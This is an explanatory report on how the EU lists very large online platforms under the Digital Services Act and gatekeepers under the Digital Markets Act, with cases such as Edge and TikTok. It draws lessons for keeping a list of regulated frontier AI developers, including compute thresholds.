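# How the EU designates very large platforms and gatekeepers, and what this teaches about keeping a list of regulated AI developers current

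## What is a list of regulated firms, and why would AI policy want one?

The European Union keeps two public lists of large technology services. Any firm or service on either list has legal duties that its smaller competitors do not have. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides what to add or remove and publishes the names. One list falls under the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other online harms, and the other under the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the power of the biggest platforms over the businesses that depend on them. Several lawmakers have now written or proposed laws that put special duties on frontier developers, the companies training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each of these laws similarly needs a way to identify the companies it covers.

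The Digital Services Act (DSA) has rules for online platforms of every size and a stricter regime for the largest, roughly those used each month by at least a tenth of the EU's population. The text published by the Council of the EU requires listed platforms and search engines to assess every year how their design and use contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, and to reduce those risks. The law professor Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists further duties, including independent audits, a public archive of advertisements and an annual supervisory fee. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's list held 28 services, including AliExpress, Zalando and ChatGPT. The Commission had added ChatGPT in August as a search engine with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is the first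 standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision, according to Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is a competition law covering "gatekeepers", firms whose search engines, app stores, operating systems or other "core platform services" stand between businesses and their customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not forbid sellers to charge different prices elsewhere, or combine people's personal data across its services without their consent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeating an infringement within eight years. These obligations apply only to gatekeepers, which is why *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called designation "critical".

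### Definitions and designations

A legislature that wants to regulate only some firms can write a self-executing definition, a legal test that binds whoever meets it. Speed limits for lorries above a certain weight work this way, and no official has to issue a decision about each lorry. The alternative is designation, in which an authority applies the test and issues a formal decision naming the firm, service or model. Both EU lists consist of designations. A platform with 60 million EU users that has not been designated owes none of the DSA's duties for very large platforms, even though it passes the test.

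A law can define which firms it covers and leave them to work out whether they meet the definition. This works well when the test is easy to apply, but tests for frontier AI are often hard to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, describes how unclear coverage leads some companies to comply out of caution with rules that do not bind them, while others break rules unintentionally and are punished. With a published list, firms, their customers and their rivals can all see who is covered.

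A designation also determines when duties begin. DSA duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider, and the main DMA duties begin six months after the decision lists the service. Because a designation is a decision addressed to a specific company, that company can challenge it in court. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both asked the EU's General Court to annul their DSA designations. Both lost and have appealed, as Peers records. A company that disputes its coverage under a self-executing definition has no such decision to challenge. It may have to wait until a regulator accuses it of a breach, or challenge the law itself.

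The drawback of a list is delay. The duties don't apply to a firm until somebody has noticed it, gathered the figures and written the decision. This designation lag, the time between a firm meeting the test and its duties beginning to apply, can be zero under a self-executing definition but never under a list.

### One firm from entry to exit

A hypothetical law puts extra duties on online marketplaces that are "essential to trade" and sets a quantitative threshold of 10 million monthly users. Larkmoor, an invented firm that runs a website for used furniture, does not have to do anything while it is below the threshold. On 1 March it counts 11 million users. It now has two months to notify the regulator, and the law presumes that its marketplace is essential to trade unless Larkmoor proves otherwise.

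Larkmoor sends a rebuttal with its notification on 1 May, giving evidence that most visitors only look at photographs and that its sellers advertise the same goods on three other sites. The regulator rejects the rebuttal and designates the marketplace on 1 July. The duties start six months later, on 1 January, so the designation lag is ten months. After some years, old furniture goes out of fashion, and the count falls to 7 million and stays there for a full year. The regulator then issues a de-designation, a decision removing the marketplace from the list, and the duties end.

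Suppose instead that Larkmoor had never passed 8 million users but handled nearly every sale of second-hand pianos in the country. A regulator might reasonably want it on the list anyway. For such cases the DMA has qualitative designation, in addition to the presumption and the rebuttal. The Commission investigates a firm's actual position and can list it even if it misses the thresholds. The DSA is blunter, since the number of users is itself the test and an unbroken year below the line ends the designation. The Commission terminated the pornography site Stripchat's designation on this basis on 27 May 2025, and the special duties lapsed four months later.

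### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator makes a false inclusion when it lists a firm that should not be covered, given the law's purpose, and a false omission when it fails to list one that should be. It can apply a threshold with perfect accuracy and still make both errors if the threshold measures the wrong thing.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the imaginary law lowered its threshold from 10 million users to 7 million, it would catch the piano marketplace, but also a dozen hobby sites that nobody depends on for a living. Raising the threshold to 15 million would exclude the hobby sites, but also any mid-sized marketplace that small shops cannot do without. As long as user numbers track importance only loosely, no threshold can eliminate both errors. Doing so would require a better measure, or a second test alongside the first.

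Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, but they missed the DMA's numerical thresholds, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. Counting monthly users suits a social network better than a service that sells computing to other companies, whose own customers may never hear its name. The Commission kept the thresholds and corrected the omission by investigating the two firms individually. This was slow, and it designated both on 8 December 2026, almost thirteen months after opening the investigations. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their durable lead and the difficulty that customers have in switching.

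### A firm, a service or a model

Whoever designs a list must also decide what kind of thing to list. The DSA list names services and gives the provider of each. The DMA list names firms and, for each, particular services. Before the cloud decisions, the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* showed seven firms and 23 services. The EU's AI Act singles out individual AI models.

Whether a list names only companies or also their services matters most when something changes. In April 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the DMA list, but Meta stayed on it for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising business. A list of company names alone could not have shown this change.

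Naming services is also difficult because it is often unclear where one service ends and another begins. Before the first designations, Bruegel asked whether Google Maps was distinct from Google Search, which shows a map to anyone looking for a restaurant. The Commission later listed them separately. A new feature can bring a service onto the list. WhatsApp joined the DSA list in January 2026 because its "Channels" feature had reached 45 million EU users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted decision designating WhatsApp as very large online platform*. Its owner was already on the list for other services, but WhatsApp still needed its own decision. It had until mid-May to comply, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*.

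A list of firms is more vulnerable to corporate restructuring. If an entry covers only one legal entity, the owner can avoid regulation by moving the business to a sister company. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) prevents this by defining an "undertaking" as the whole group under common control. It also forbids firms from splitting up a service to stay under the thresholds.

Models change fastest, since a developer may release several in a year. A list of models needs a new entry for each, while a list of developers covers new releases automatically. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers, perhaps those above a certain annual spending on AI research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the more basic problem that, if future models keep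 learning after release, there may be no fixed object to list. Regulating the firm avoids that problem, but a spending test could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

A regulator could decide which firms to list by measuring either the firms themselves or their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, from thresholds based on a model's cost, performance or number of commercial users.

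### Are frontier developers few and easy to identify?

Much of the case for a developer list depends on the assumption that the firms at the frontier are few and easy for a regulator to identify. People usually believe this because of the amount of computation that frontier development involves.

Training an AI model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number performed per second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would need more than 600 years to reach GPT-4's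 total, while ten thousand such chips would need a little over three weeks.

Few organisations own ten thousand such chips, and those that do are hard to overlook. Belfield therefore thought in September 2024 that governance could focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number at five to ten in the United States alone, so the two estimates differ despite the matching figures, though both are small. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can also see who is scaling up by tracking chips and energy.

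Training compute also has practical advantages as a threshold. LawAI notes that developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That is closer to what people mean by "frontier", but no company can apply it from its own records alone, and a system's status may change whenever a competitor releases a new one.

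A list built on this assumption can become outdated when new companies enter the field. Belfield concedes that the situation would change if better algorithms appeared, if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if more compute stopped bringing reliable gains. Any of these could let in companies that regulators had not been watching.

The trigger can also stop tracking risk. It uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved largely through a different kind of training and by computing for longer on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that the governor vetoed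 that month. No known model had crossed that threshold when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) appeared. Over time, a fixed threshold fails in the opposite way and covers ordinary models, because computing gets cheaper.

LawAI shows that successive drafts of SB 1047 guarded first against false omission and then against false inclusion. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* expected to perform similarly to such models. The final version dropped the performance test and covered models that exceeded the compute threshold *and* cost over $100 million to train. How to count the compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or used in a failed run that has to restart from an earlier point. Developers have a reason to prefer whichever answer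 keeps them under the threshold.

Finally, developers can reorganise by merging, spinning off their research arms or training models on another company's machines. Belfield already proposes regulating both the technology giants and the firms in "compute partnerships" with them. A group definition like the DMA's would cover a developer's subsidiary, but it would not treat two separate companies that share a training run by contract as one group unless one could exercise decisive influence over the other.

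## How do the two EU laws put a service or firm on the list?

Under both laws, a company must first count its own users. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), it publishes the count, and the Commission designates any online platform or search engine that reaches 45 million users. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it compares several figures with thresholds and, if it meets them all, must notify the Commission within two months. The DSA sets out its procedure in two articles, 24 and 33. The DMA's procedure takes longer to explain because the figures are only evidence of a firm's power over the businesses that depend on it, which is harder to measure.

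### Publishing the user count

The DSA's special regime covers online platforms and online search engines. An online platform stores information that its users supply and shows it to the public, as a social network or a marketplace does. An online search engine answers queries with results from across the web. Since 17 February 2023, Article 24(2) has required providers of both to publish a user count for each service at least every six months. The count is the average monthly number of "active recipients" in the EU over the previous six months, and it must appear in a publicly accessible part of the website or app.

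"Active recipients" is a broad term. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a non-binding reading of the law by its officials, includes people who browse a marketplace without logging in or buying anything, the traders who post the listings, and the companies that advertise beside them. For a search engine, only people who enter a query and see results count. Providers should count someone with a phone and a laptop once, where they can, and may leave out bots, but the law does not permit them to track people to improve the figure. Article 33(3) lets the Commission set a binding method of calculation, but it had not done so when the first counts were due, so each provider had to work out its own.

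Providers do not have to send the figure to anyone, though the guidance encouraged them to email it to the Commission, along with their method. But under Article 24(3), the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the provider has its EU base, can demand an up-to-date count at any time and ask how the provider calculated it. A coordinator with reason to think a service has reached 45 million users must tell the Commission.

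The DSA also addresses services that grow quickly. EU laws open with numbered explanatory notes called recitals, which courts use to interpret the articles. According to recital 78, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission or the coordinator should be able to request more frequent counts from a platform whose audience may expand rapidly. The recital lists high turnover and high market value as signs of such growth. A company's finances can therefore affect how closely regulators watch it under the DSA, but they are not part of the test for designation.

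Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, as EU law defines them, from publishing a regular user count, though they must still provide one on request. This exemption is based on company size and doesn't affect designation, which is based on the number of users. A firm with ten employees and 50 million EU users would still go on the list.

### The line at 45 million

The threshold of 45 million is 10% of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, Article 33(2) requires the Commission to reset the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to a whole number of millions. The EU had roughly 450 million inhabitants in 2020, so the population would have to grow by more than 22 million for the threshold to rise, to about 47 million. The actual increase was 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article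 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), so the threshold stayed at 45 million.

The Commission can adjust this number only for changes in population. If it concluded that platforms with 30 million users were just as dangerous, it could not lower the threshold to include them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the law.

Lawmakers asked for an early check on the threshold, and in 2025 the European Commission reported that it was "well calibrated" to capture services that may cause systemic harm. The Commission's main evidence was that it had designated more services, of more kinds, than it had forecast before the law passed. This shows that the threshold captures a varied group of large services, but it is weak evidence about whether the threshold wrongly leaves services out, because it doesn't cover those just below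 it. The next evaluation is due by 17 November 2027.

### From designation to duties, and back

Article 33(4) requires the Commission to designate any service that reaches 45 million users. The Commission first consults the member state where the provider is based, or takes account of what the coordinator there has reported. It can use the published count, the provider's answers to its questions or any other information it has. If it relies on more than the published count, it must give the provider 10 working days to comment on its preliminary findings. A provider cannot avoid designation by publishing nothing or ignoring requests, because the Commission may then decide on the information available.

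Article 33 sets no deadline for this decision. The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023, about two months after the first user counts were due. The DSA fixes only the time between notification and the start of the provider's duties, which is four months. The provider must complete its first assessment of its service's risks by the end of that period. For ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on 31 August 2026, that period runs until around the end of 2026.

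Leaving the list takes longer than joining it, because the same four months start only after the service has spent an unbroken year below the line. If a service's average fell below the line on 1 January 2027 and never recovered, the special duties would still apply to it until at least May 2028. Without this delay, a service with an audience of around 45 million could join and leave the list every few months, building up and dismantling its compliance staff each time.

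### The three conditions for a gatekeeper

The DMA begins with a closed list of ten kinds of core platform service:

- online intermediation services, which include marketplaces and app stores
- search engines
- social networks
- video-sharing platforms
- messaging services
- operating systems
- web browsers
- virtual assistants
- cloud computing
- online advertising, if the firm also provides one of the other nine

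A firm that provides none of the core platform services listed in the DMA cannot be a gatekeeper, however large it is. AI models are not on that list, so a chatbot could come under the DMA only if it fitted an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants.

Article 3(1) then sets three conditions. The firm must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers. And it must hold an "entrenched and durable position", or be on course to hold one in the near future. All three call for judgement, so a firm and a regulator could argue over each for years. Article 3(2) reduces the room for dispute by attaching numerical thresholds to every condition. A company that meets all the thresholds qualifies "in principle" as a gatekeeper, according to the law firm Linklaters.

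The law presumes a significant impact if the firm provides the same core platform service in at least three member states and passes one of two financial tests. One is EU turnover of €7.5 billion or more a year for three financial years running, up to the latest. The other is a market value that averaged €75 billion or more over the latest year alone. According to the recitals, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, high turnover shows that a firm with this many users already makes substantial money from them, while a high market value suggests that it soon could. A highly valued firm can therefore pass with very little revenue. Both figures also indicate financial strength, which a firm can use to buy potential rivals.

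The thresholds for the gateway condition are 45 million monthly end users in the EU and 10,000 yearly business users established there. The DMA requires both because a gatekeeper's power comes from standing between the two groups. An app with 100 million end users but no business users could not use its position to impose unfair terms on businesses. Because the business users must be established in the EU, a marketplace with 60 million European shoppers would miss the second threshold if nearly all its sellers were based elsewhere.

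Finally, the law presumes that a position is entrenched and durable if the service met both of these user thresholds in each of the last three financial years. This keeps out services that are popular for only a year or two.

Both laws use the figure of 45 million users, but they count users differently. The DSA adds shoppers, traders and advertisers together, while the DMA counts customers and businesses separately and averages over most of a financial year. Under the DMA's annex on counting, a firm may leave out a month with an unusual peak or slump, but not one with an annual sale, because the sale recurs every year.

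The annex also defines activity separately for each kind of service, so the same threshold is easy for some services to reach and hard for others. Every business with a website in a search engine's index is a business user of that search engine, so any serious search engine will have far more than 10,000 business users. For cloud computing, the annex counts a business as a business user only if it provides its own cloud services from the provider's infrastructure. A bank that runs its payment system on a rented cloud would seem to add at most one to the number of end users, even if millions of people use the bank. This helps explain how the two largest cloud providers in the EU could miss the thresholds.

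### Two months, 45 working days, six months

A firm that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two months at the latest, and supply the figures for each service that qualifies. An existing gatekeeper must also notify the Commission when another of its services meets the user thresholds for three years. If a takeover brings a further service over the user thresholds, the two months run from the date the deal is completed.

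The Commission then has 45 working days (nine weeks if there are no public holidays) to designate the firm. This period starts only when the Commission has complete information, so an incomplete notification delays the decision. The firm may argue in its notification that it should not be designated, and the Commission may investigate firms that do not meet the numerical thresholds.

The main gatekeeper obligations apply only to the services that the decision lists as important gateways in their own right, and the firm has six months from the listing to comply. For Microsoft, the European Commission lists LinkedIn and the Windows operating system for personal computers. Its search engine, Bing, is on the DSA list with 119 million users but is not on the DMA list, so the gatekeeper obligations do not apply to it.

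The six-month grace period applies to the obligations in Articles 5, 6 and 7, which concern how a gatekeeper treats its users and the businesses that depend on it. It does not apply to Article 14, which requires a gatekeeper to report planned acquisitions in the digital sector to the Commission. These reports help the Commission keep the list up to date because they must include the user numbers of any core platform service involved.

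The first round followed this timetable closely. The DMA became applicable on 2 May 2023, the Commission designated six firms in early September, and the main obligations took effect in March 2024. That makes ten months from start to finish, but those firms had been large for years. For a newcomer the three-year condition adds far more. If a video-sharing app passed 45 million users in January 2024 and stayed above that number, and its owner met the other tests, the events would run as follows:

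| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The app passes 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| 31 December 2026 | It completes its third financial year above the user thresholds |
| End of February 2027 | Last date for the firm to notify the Commission |
| Early May 2027 | Last date for designation, if the notification was complete |
| Early November 2027 | The main obligations begin |

The firm was designated ten months after it met the whole test, and nearly four years after the app became large. The DSA has no such waiting period. Temu began operating its marketplace in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission put it on the DSA list thirteen months later, when it was still too new to meet the DMA's presumption.

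The DMA requires this wait because it targets positions that competitors cannot easily overturn, and it takes time to tell whether a firm holds one. The drafters foresaw that waiting might sometimes be a mistake, because a market can "tip", meaning that one firm gains such an advantage that its position becomes unassailable (Recital 26). The Commission can designate a firm early, after an investigation, if its position is likely to become entrenched soon. It may then impose only the obligations needed to keep the market open.

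### The price of keeping quiet

The DMA relies on firms to report themselves, so it penalises those that don't. Under Article 30(3), the Commission can fine a firm up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently failing to notify, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the firm answers a formal request for information. For a firm with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €500 million and the maximum daily penalty is about €6.8 million.

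These fines are large, but a gatekeeper that breaks its main obligations risks 10% of its turnover, ten times as much. Judging by the fines alone, a firm might decide not to notify. Self-reporting still works, partly because the regulator could find most of these firms without it. A company with a market value of €75 billion and 45 million European users is hard to overlook, so keeping quiet would probably fail. If the company fails to notify and then does not supply the information that the Commission requests, Article 3(3) allows the Commission to designate it on the facts available.

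A firm might instead try to look smaller than it is by splitting its services to get around the thresholds. Article 13 bans this, whether the firm does it by contract, by technical means or in any other way. If the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand whatever information it needs to find out, and it can still designate the firm.

The annex adds rules on what counts as a distinct service. A marketplace with 60 million users cannot report its German, French and Spanish websites as three services with 20 million each, because a different web address or territory is not enough to make a service distinct. But a firm must treat two services as distinct if people use them for different purposes, even when it offers them in a single app. Companies can therefore have honest reasons to divide their figures, and the Commission has to distinguish these from attempts at evasion. The ban in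 Article 13 covers only splits that a firm makes to circumvent the thresholds. A company that sells half its business to an independent buyer for ordinary commercial reasons does not break it.

Articles 24 and 33 of the DSA contain no similar ban. Recital 77 comes closest, since it treats different websites and apps as ways of reaching the same service and says providers should count a person who uses several of them only once.

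### How Article 4 keeps the gatekeeper list current

A regulator has to correct its list as firms grow, shrink and change their products. Under the DSA, it does this mostly by using six-monthly user counts. A gatekeeper's designation under the DMA depends on its market position as well as its size, so Article 4 provides for reviews.

The Commission can amend or repeal a designation at any time, on its own initiative or at the firm's request. It can do so if the facts behind the decision have changed substantially, or if the original information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

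Under Article 4 of the DMA, the Commission "may" end a designation, whereas under the DSA it "shall" end one after the service has spent a year below the user threshold. A gatekeeper whose service drops to 40 million users therefore stays on the list until the Commission decides otherwise, and Article 4 sets no deadline for answering a request for removal. On 5 March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to remove Facebook Marketplace from the list, according to the Commission's annual report for 2025. The Commission removed it more than thirteen months later.

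The Commission must also review every gatekeeper at least once every three years, even without a request. It checks whether the firm still meets the three conditions of Article 3(1) and whether the list of its services needs to change. If the facts have changed, it confirms, amends or repeals the designation. The gatekeeper's obligations continue during the review, so a firm gains nothing by delaying it. For the six firms that the Commission designated in September 2023, the first review was due by September 2026.

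Those reviews deal with firms wrongly included on the list. To find firms wrongly left off, the Commission must examine at least once a year whether any new firms meet the three conditions. This search extends beyond firms that pass the numerical thresholds, because a firm below them can still meet the conditions. If three or more member states suspect that a firm should be a gatekeeper, they can also submit evidence and request an investigation under Article 41. The Commission then has four months to examine whether there are reasonable grounds to open one. The Commission must also publish its designation decisions and keep an up-to-date public list of gatekeepers and their services.

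The thresholds themselves are much harder to change. The Commission can update the methods for counting users and calculating market value, but recital 22 rules out using this power to alter the thresholds. The €7.5 billion and €75 billion thresholds are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, €75 billion would be worth about €61.5 billion in today's money after ten years, and the DMA would gradually extend to smaller firms than it was written to cover. The DSA avoids this problem because its only threshold is a share of the population.

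Only the legislature can correct such a drift. Article 53 requires the Commission to evaluate the DMA every three years, including the list of core platform services, and to propose legislation if necessary. The European Commission's *Report on the Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the first of these evaluations, concluded that the law "does not need to be revised". The Commission had only about two years of experience to go on, because gatekeepers did not have to comply with the main obligations until March 2024. The report named AI and cloud computing as areas that need particular attention.

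### Why a headcount is enough for only one of the laws

The two procedures differ so much because the laws address different problems. The DSA deals with how a service affects its users, and the number of people it can affect depends on the size of its audience. If a recommendation system promotes dangerous medical advice, it can mislead far more people on a platform with 100 million users than on one with 100,000. Recital 76 likewise says that the largest services can cause risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. The Commission describes the threshold as based exclusively on reach.

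One objection to listing services by audience size is that equally large services are not equally dangerous. Wikipedia, with 151.1 million monthly users in the EU, is on the same list as pornography sites and social networks. Amazon raised a version of this objection in court, arguing that online shops do not pose systemic risks and that the EU could have achieved its aims by less burdensome means. Peers recounts that the General Court rejected the argument, finding that marketplaces carry a systemic risk of illegal content, that other ways of choosing the platforms would not necessarily be more proportionate, and that the law may treat larger companies differently because they present bigger risks. Amazon's appeal is pending.

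A better defence of the headcount is that the duties it triggers vary with risk. Article 34 requires each provider's risk assessment to be specific to its service and proportionate to the risks, so an encyclopaedia that finds few dangers has less to correct than a social network that finds many. A wrongly included service still has to pay for things like audits, so the duties only partly make up for the crudeness of the test.

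Audience size alone would be a poor test under the DMA. The law aims to keep digital markets "contestable", which means that new firms have a fair chance of challenging established ones, and to stop gatekeepers from imposing unfair terms on businesses. A service with 50 million users may be unable to impose such terms if its customers also use rival services, because businesses can reach them there instead. Recital 15 therefore says that providing a core platform service raises concern only if the firm is also an important gateway, with a significant impact and a position that is likely to last.

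Competition authorities traditionally establish a firm's power case by case, by defining the market and studying how customers behave, which can take years. The DMA's thresholds replace most of that work with figures that a firm can look up in its own records. None of these figures directly measures how hard the firm would be to displace. But high revenue or market value, many customers and dependent businesses, and three years without decline together make it likely, but not certain, that a firm is a gatekeeper. The law therefore presumes that a firm meeting the thresholds is a gatekeeper and lets it try to rebut that presumption.

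Wrongly listing a firm also has worse consequences under the DMA than under the DSA. Many of the DMA's obligations are outright prohibitions, and they apply in full to every listed service. A listed firm that lacks a gatekeeper's power cannot reduce its obligations by showing that it does little harm. There is therefore a stronger reason to allow exceptions to the DMA's numerical thresholds than to the DSA's.

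The table sets out the two procedures side by side.

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unit listed | An individual online platform or search engine, with the name of its provider | A firm, including its whole corporate group, and the particular services that make it a gatekeeper |
| Trigger | At least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, averaged over six months | Three conditions of market power. The law presumes them from €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, the same service in three member states, and 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users for three years |
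| Who reports | The provider publishes its count every six months and sends it to regulators on request. The national coordinator alerts the Commission | The firm notifies the Commission |
| Deadlines | None for the Commission's decision. Duties begin four months after notification of the decision | Two months for the firm to notify, 45 working days for the Commission to decide, six months for the firm to comply |
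| Exceptions | Article 33 has none for large services that claim to be low-risk | A firm can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can designate a firm below the thresholds after an investigation |
| Exit | The Commission must end the designation after an uninterrupted year below 45 million. Duties lapse four months after notification | The Commission may amend or repeal the designation if the facts change substantially or the original information was wrong |
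| Periodic review | No separate review of each designation, but a new count at least every six months | Every gatekeeper at least every three years, and a search for new ones at least every year |

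## When does the Commission depart from the numbers?

The thresholds in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) can lead to false inclusions and false omissions, and the law has a correction for each. Article 3(5) lets a firm that meets the thresholds submit a rebuttal. Articles 3(8) and 17 let the Commission investigate a service that misses the thresholds and list it anyway. By December 2026, the Commission had accepted rebuttals for at least a dozen services and had added three through investigations.

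### What a rebuttal has to show

A firm submits its rebuttal along with its notification. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the first judgment on a gatekeeper designation, the General Court of the European Union explained that the firm must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception. It must argue that, although it meets every threshold, it lacks a significant impact, an important gateway or an entrenched position because of the circumstances in which its service operates. The Commission then decides whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

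The Commission must respond within the usual 45 working days. It can reject weak arguments and list the service, or accept strong ones and leave the service off. It can also open a market investigation and question competitors and business users before deciding. It aims to finish these investigations within five months, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The service stays off the list in the meantime, so a firm that triggers an investigation gains several months without gatekeeper obligations even if the Commission eventually lists the service. If a plausible doubt were enough to trigger an investigation, every firm would have a reason to raise doubts.

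The DMA also limits what a firm can argue. Recital 23 directs the Commission to evidence that bears directly on the thresholds, such as how small the service is overall. It excludes economic arguments about market boundaries or how a firm's size benefits its customers, because lawmakers adopted the thresholds to avoid such questions.

The evidence need not be numerical. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, complained that the Commission had ignored its "qualitative" evidence. The Commission replied that it had examined this evidence wherever it related directly to the thresholds. The General Court of the European Union doubted that qualitative and quantitative evidence could be cleanly separated, since a qualitative argument often rests on figures. It also pointed out that the three conditions for being a gatekeeper are not expressed in figures.

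### The rebuttals that succeeded

In each of the successful cases, the firm argued that its service was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

| Service | Firm | Notification | Commission's decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet Browser | Alphabet, Microsoft, Samsung | July 2023 | Accepted at once, 5 September 2023 | Nine weeks |
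| iMessage | Apple | July 2023 | Accepted after an investigation, 12 February 2024 | Seven months |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | July 2023 | Accepted after an investigation, 12 February 2024 | Seven months |
| X Ads, TikTok Ads | X, ByteDance | March 2024 | Accepted at once, 13 May 2024 | Ten weeks |
| X (the social network) | X | March 2024 | Accepted after an investigation, 16 October 2024 | Seven and a half months |
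| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Apple | November 2025 | Accepted at once, 5 February 2026 | Ten weeks |

Samsung and X had no other services on the list, so these decisions kept them out of the regime. The other firms were already gatekeepers for different services or became so on the same day.

The Commission announced its decisions on Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser together, with one brief explanation that they did not qualify as gateways. This makes sense for email because a shop can write to a Gmail address from any other email service, so it doesn't need Google's permission to reach Gmail users. In Apple's case, the Commission pointed to size, finding that relatively few people in the EU used Apple Maps and that Apple Ads was a very small part of the online advertising business.

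The Commission investigated five rebuttals and decided all of them in the firm's favour. The sample is small, but it suggests that the Commission opens an investigation only when it already finds the argument strong. If so, it might have been able to accept some of these rebuttals at once, without a five-month investigation. But an investigation gives competitors a chance to object, and one of them objected strongly to the decision on Edge.

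### How a browser with millions of users escaped

Microsoft's web browser, Edge, which comes installed on Windows computers, shows how a service can comfortably pass the user thresholds without having much power. Under the DMA's annex on counting, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex E*, everyone who uses a browser at least once in a month counts as a user. Someone who opens Edge on a new computer only to download Google's Chrome is an Edge user for that month. The browser's business users include every business whose website somebody has visited with it during the year, so almost any browser on a popular device will have many users of both kinds.

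Microsoft argued that people did little of their browsing in Edge, and the Commission agreed. PPC Land, citing the court file, reports that Edge accounted for 5.8% of web page views in Europe across all devices in December 2022, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. When the Commission questioned business users and other companies that worked with browsers, fewer than a third called Edge important or crucial.

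Opera, a Norwegian company that makes a rival browser, asked the General Court to annul the decision not to list Edge. If the Commission had listed Edge, Microsoft would have had to show Edge users a menu of alternative browsers, probably including Opera's. The Commission argued that Opera had no right to sue, partly because it had given late and incomplete answers during the investigation. The court disagreed because the decision directly affected Opera's position and the DMA gives third parties no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission asks them. A competitor can therefore sometimes challenge a decision to leave a service off the list. If only listed firms could sue, the courts would never correct a wrongful omission.

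Opera then lost on the substance on 2 September 2026. It had argued that comparing browsers' usage amounted to market analysis, which recital 23 forbids. The judges held that officials can compare the sizes of services without deciding which of them compete in the same market.

This distinction is hard to maintain because the result depends heavily on which devices are included. On Windows computers alone, Edge accounted for 20–30% of the time people spent browsing, compared with 5.8% across all devices. The court chose the wider comparison because the DMA lists "web browsers" as a single category, without dividing them by device. Even on Windows, where Edge comes preinstalled, Chrome had 50–60%. Opera pointed out that people had to use Edge to download any other browser. The judges accepted this but observed that Chrome and Firefox had overcome the obstacle.

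The court also accepted an argument about Microsoft's control over Edge. The browser displays web pages using Blink, software from the Chromium project that Microsoft can propose changes to but cannot change on its own. According to the European Union's summary of the judgment, this reduces Microsoft's ability to control key aspects of the browser. The code is open, so Microsoft could in theory modify its own copy. But it had adopted Blink because websites worked badly with its previous software, and a modified version might have brought that problem back.

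### TikTok, the challenger with 125 million users

ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption for TikTok at the same time as Microsoft did for Edge, but the Commission rejected its arguments at the first stage, without opening an investigation. ByteDance submitted them on 3 July 2023, and the Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July. ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September.

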